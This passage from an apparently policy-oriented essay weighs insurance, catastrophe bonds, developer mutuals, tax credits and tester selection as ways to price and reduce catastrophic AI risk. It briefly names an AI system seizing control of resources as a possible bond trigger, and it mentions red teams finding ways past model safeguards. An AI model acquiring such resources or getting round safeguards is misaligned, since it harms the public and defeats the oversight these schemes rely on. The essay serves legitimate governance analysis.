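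Trout wrote this article while affiliated with AIUC. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), which presents the research for a wider audience, Trout had completed the research before joining the company, and the company did not fund it.

### Losses too large to insure

Some insurers are already excluding AI risks from their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to build an AI insurance market. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030, but they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures in the underlying models. Three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, so one defect could lead to thousands of claims. With that exclusion, the companies that make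 those models would not be insured against the risk a charge would most need to cover.

Trout and colleagues say private insurers could cope with a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but would need governments to cover most of the losses from anything much larger. Anthropic has issued warnings to investors as it prepares to sell shares to the public, and Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* reports that the company also has a message for insurers.

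A cap on an insurer's payout also caps the discount for a safeguard. In the first worked example, a developer had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that risk. Under a charge on the full expected harm, the safeguard saves the developer $500 million a year. If the developer instead buys a policy that pays at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year, and halving it saves the developer about $5 million plus the insurer's markup. Even if the test were perfect and the discount percentage exactly right, the developer would have no financial reason to add the safeguard.

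Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring against smaller disasters may help control larger ones with related causes. For example, a shutdown system that stops a $5 billion accident might well stop a worse one. But an insured developer might concentrate on preventing the accidents its policy covers and neglect the rest.

### Catastrophe bonds

Bond investors have far more money than insurers do, and Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes using it to cover extreme AI risks. The proposal is based on catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors.

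A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets. Each year without a specified AI disaster, the developer would pay the investors a return, called the coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If such a disaster happened, some or all of the money would pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.

Reti and Weil guess that investors should expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors want extra pay for a risk that nobody understands well, so the coupon adds a multiple of the expected loss:

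coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The multiple on past catastrophe bonds was roughly 2 to 5. Reti and Weil suppose five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million together. That would support about $350 million of coverage at a 14% coupon, or $500 million at 10%. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The safety discount would come from a surcharge that varies with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices and controls. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating and expect its inputs to come from organizations that already test models, such as AISI, METR and Apollo Research.

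If the index convinced investors that a developer's expected loss was 1% instead of 2%, the same formula would give a coupon of 5% to 7%, saving the developer $5 million to $7 million a year on $100 million of coverage. That saving is five to seven times the $1 million reduction in expected losses, but it is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe, since even $500 million is only 0.05% of $1 trillion.

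Using the index to set the discount would raise all the problems that make a credit hard to set. The index would have to estimate what each model could do without safeguards, and how the safeguards fail when someone attacks them together. It would then have to convert a score into a probability. A developer that moves from 60 points to 80 is presumably safer, but investors need to know whether its risk has fallen by a tenth or by half. Existing tests of models do not show how to make that conversion.

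The answer also depends on what counts as a disaster. The bond could pay out when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. That is faster, but a developer could lower the chance of that event without preventing other disasters. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. Each developer's own safeguards would then matter less, as Reti and Weil acknowledge, although the surcharge could restore some of the incentive.

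Bonds have one advantage over a table of credits, because investors who trust a lenient index lose their own money. They can demand a higher coupon than the index implies or refuse to buy, and Reti and Weil point out that a failure to sell the bonds would itself be informative. That failure would be hard to interpret, however, since investors might stay away because they think the risk is high, because they can't judge it, or because an AI disaster would also reduce the value of their technology shares.

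### Developers insuring one another

The people best able to judge a developer's safeguards mostly work for its competitors. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes using their expertise through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers would cover one another's losses, so each would have a financial reason to object if a rival exaggerated its safeguards. The mutual would also enforce safety standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research.

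Owners of US nuclear plants already share losses in a similar way. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they buy $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute, which brings the total available to more than $16 billion.

The more a developer could lose, the more closely it would examine its rivals. Suppose five developers share losses equally, up to $10 billion, and one of them claims a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe when the true figure is 0.05%. Each of the other four then has an expected loss of $1 million a year from that rival instead of $200,000, and the extra $800,000 would hardly pay for a serious test.

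Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal in Lawfare would give frontier developers more to lose by making them jointly liable for any catastrophic damage that the responsible company cannot pay for. If that company could pay $100 billion of a $1 trillion loss, the other four would each owe $225 billion. The same exaggeration would then cost each of them $90 million a year in expected losses, enough to pay for a great deal of testing. But few companies could pay $225 billion, and one that expects to go bankrupt anyway may stop caring about the exact amount.

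Friedman also expects joint liability to encourage developers to share safety techniques, because a rival's improvement would lower everyone's exposure (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). This is an attraction of both schemes, since a shared technique could reduce risk across the industry, while one kept behind a patent or trade secret makes only its owner safer.

Developers might judge each other less reliably if a government used the mutual's ratings to set its own charge. All the members would pay less if the standards were lenient, and the extra risk would fall mainly on outsiders. Members could also mark down a competitor to delay its next model. A mutual with only about five members also has little room to spread a loss, while the US nuclear pool draws on dozens of reactors.

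### Tax credits and the meaning of "security"

Tax credits reward spending, which avoids the problem of measuring risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a 25% credit for spending on security research above a baseline. A developer with a baseline of $100 million that spends $140 million would get 25% of the extra $40 million, or $10 million, off its taxes.

The baseline is meant to avoid paying for research the developer would have done anyway, but it does this imperfectly in a fast-growing industry. If a company doubles in size and its security budget doubles from $100 million to $200 million, it would earn $25 million even though it spends no more on security relative to its size.

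Relabeling existing work would be even easier. A developer already pays engineers to control access to its data centers, keep its service running and stop customers' accounts from being hijacked. If its accountants reclassified $200 million of this work as security research, the credit would rise by $50 million without any change in the work. Auditors could confirm the spending, but they would have to decide whether each project was research and whether it was about security.

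A baseline that moves with past spending would limit the gain from relabeling, but it would also weaken the incentive to spend more. If the baseline is the average of the previous three years' spending, a developer that spends an extra dollar this year gets 25 cents now, but its baseline is a third of a dollar higher in each of the next three years. As long as its spending stays above the baseline, it loses about 8 cents of credit in each of those years. Over the four years, the credit is worth almost nothing apart from the benefit of getting the money early.

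Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel make a broader case in *Racing to Safety* (2024) for using tax policy to encourage safety by design. Building safety in from the start is good engineering, but it makes it harder to detect when developers relabel ordinary spending as safety spending. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both less dangerous and easier to sell. If the tax break rewarded spending on such work, a developer could plausibly classify 10% or 60% of its training budget as safety spending, and its invoices would not show which figure was right.

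A tax credit would be harder to abuse if it covered only payments to approved outside testers, or equipment that an inspector can see, such as hardware that protects a model's weights. A developer could still pay for a bad test, but it could no longer claim its existing payroll as safety spending. The credit would also have to be refundable to help a developer that makes no profit and so owes little tax.

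Trout prefers insurance to tax credits and other market-based schemes because insurance is a mature industry and the alternatives seem to recreate what it already does. For catastrophes, though, insurance is limited by what an insurer can afford to lose. A tax credit does not have that limit, and it could support research that no insurer would reward because every competitor can use the results.

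### Who chooses the tester

Except for a credit based purely on spending, all these schemes need someone to examine the developer, and the developer gains if it can choose a lenient examiner. Credit ratings, which Reti and Weil use as a comparison, had this weakness. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities later failed. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when Florida homeowners hire their own inspectors.

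Some writers would still let developers choose who oversees them, with a government checking the result. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that companies buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. Competition among these regulators might produce better and cheaper testing methods. It might also produce lenient regulators, unless the government can identify them and withdraw their licenses. To do that, the government would need some of the expertise it hoped the private regulators would supply.

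More than 500 firms in Britain offer some kind of AI assurance, but few if any are accredited by the national accreditation body. Such a firm loses little if it approves a system that later causes harm. Trout and colleagues propose relying on insurers instead, because an insurer has to pay the claim. In a similar argument published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout adds that insurers want fewer accidents because this lets them offer cheaper policies and win more customers.

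Schwarcz and Wolff reply, in effect, that competition for customers discourages insurers from assessing risks closely. Cyber insurers kept using questionnaires partly because clients and brokers disliked intrusive assessments and could take their business elsewhere. Trout and colleagues recognize the danger of a race to the bottom and hope that common standards will prevent it. An insurer that pays at most $10 billion also has no financial reason to look for a flaw that could turn a $10 billion accident into a $1 trillion one.

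It would be safer to have developers pay for testing but not choose the tester. They could pay into a common fund in proportion to their charge, and the regulator could assign a tester from an approved list. The fee would be the same whatever the tester found, and the tester could not work for that developer for some years afterwards. However, few teams can test a leading model, and a new team needs time to learn how the system works. A regulator could also assign weak testers without realizing it.

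The regulator can check a testing team's work by having a second team repeat some of the tests without seeing the first team's results. If the second team finds 15 ways past the safeguards and the first team had reported 12 of them, the first team probably finds about 80% of what a competent tester would. If the first team had reported only 3 of the 15, the regulator should stop using it and review the discounts based on its work. Two teams can still miss the same weakness, especially if they trained together or use the same tools, so the regulator should choose a second team that is independent and uses different methods.
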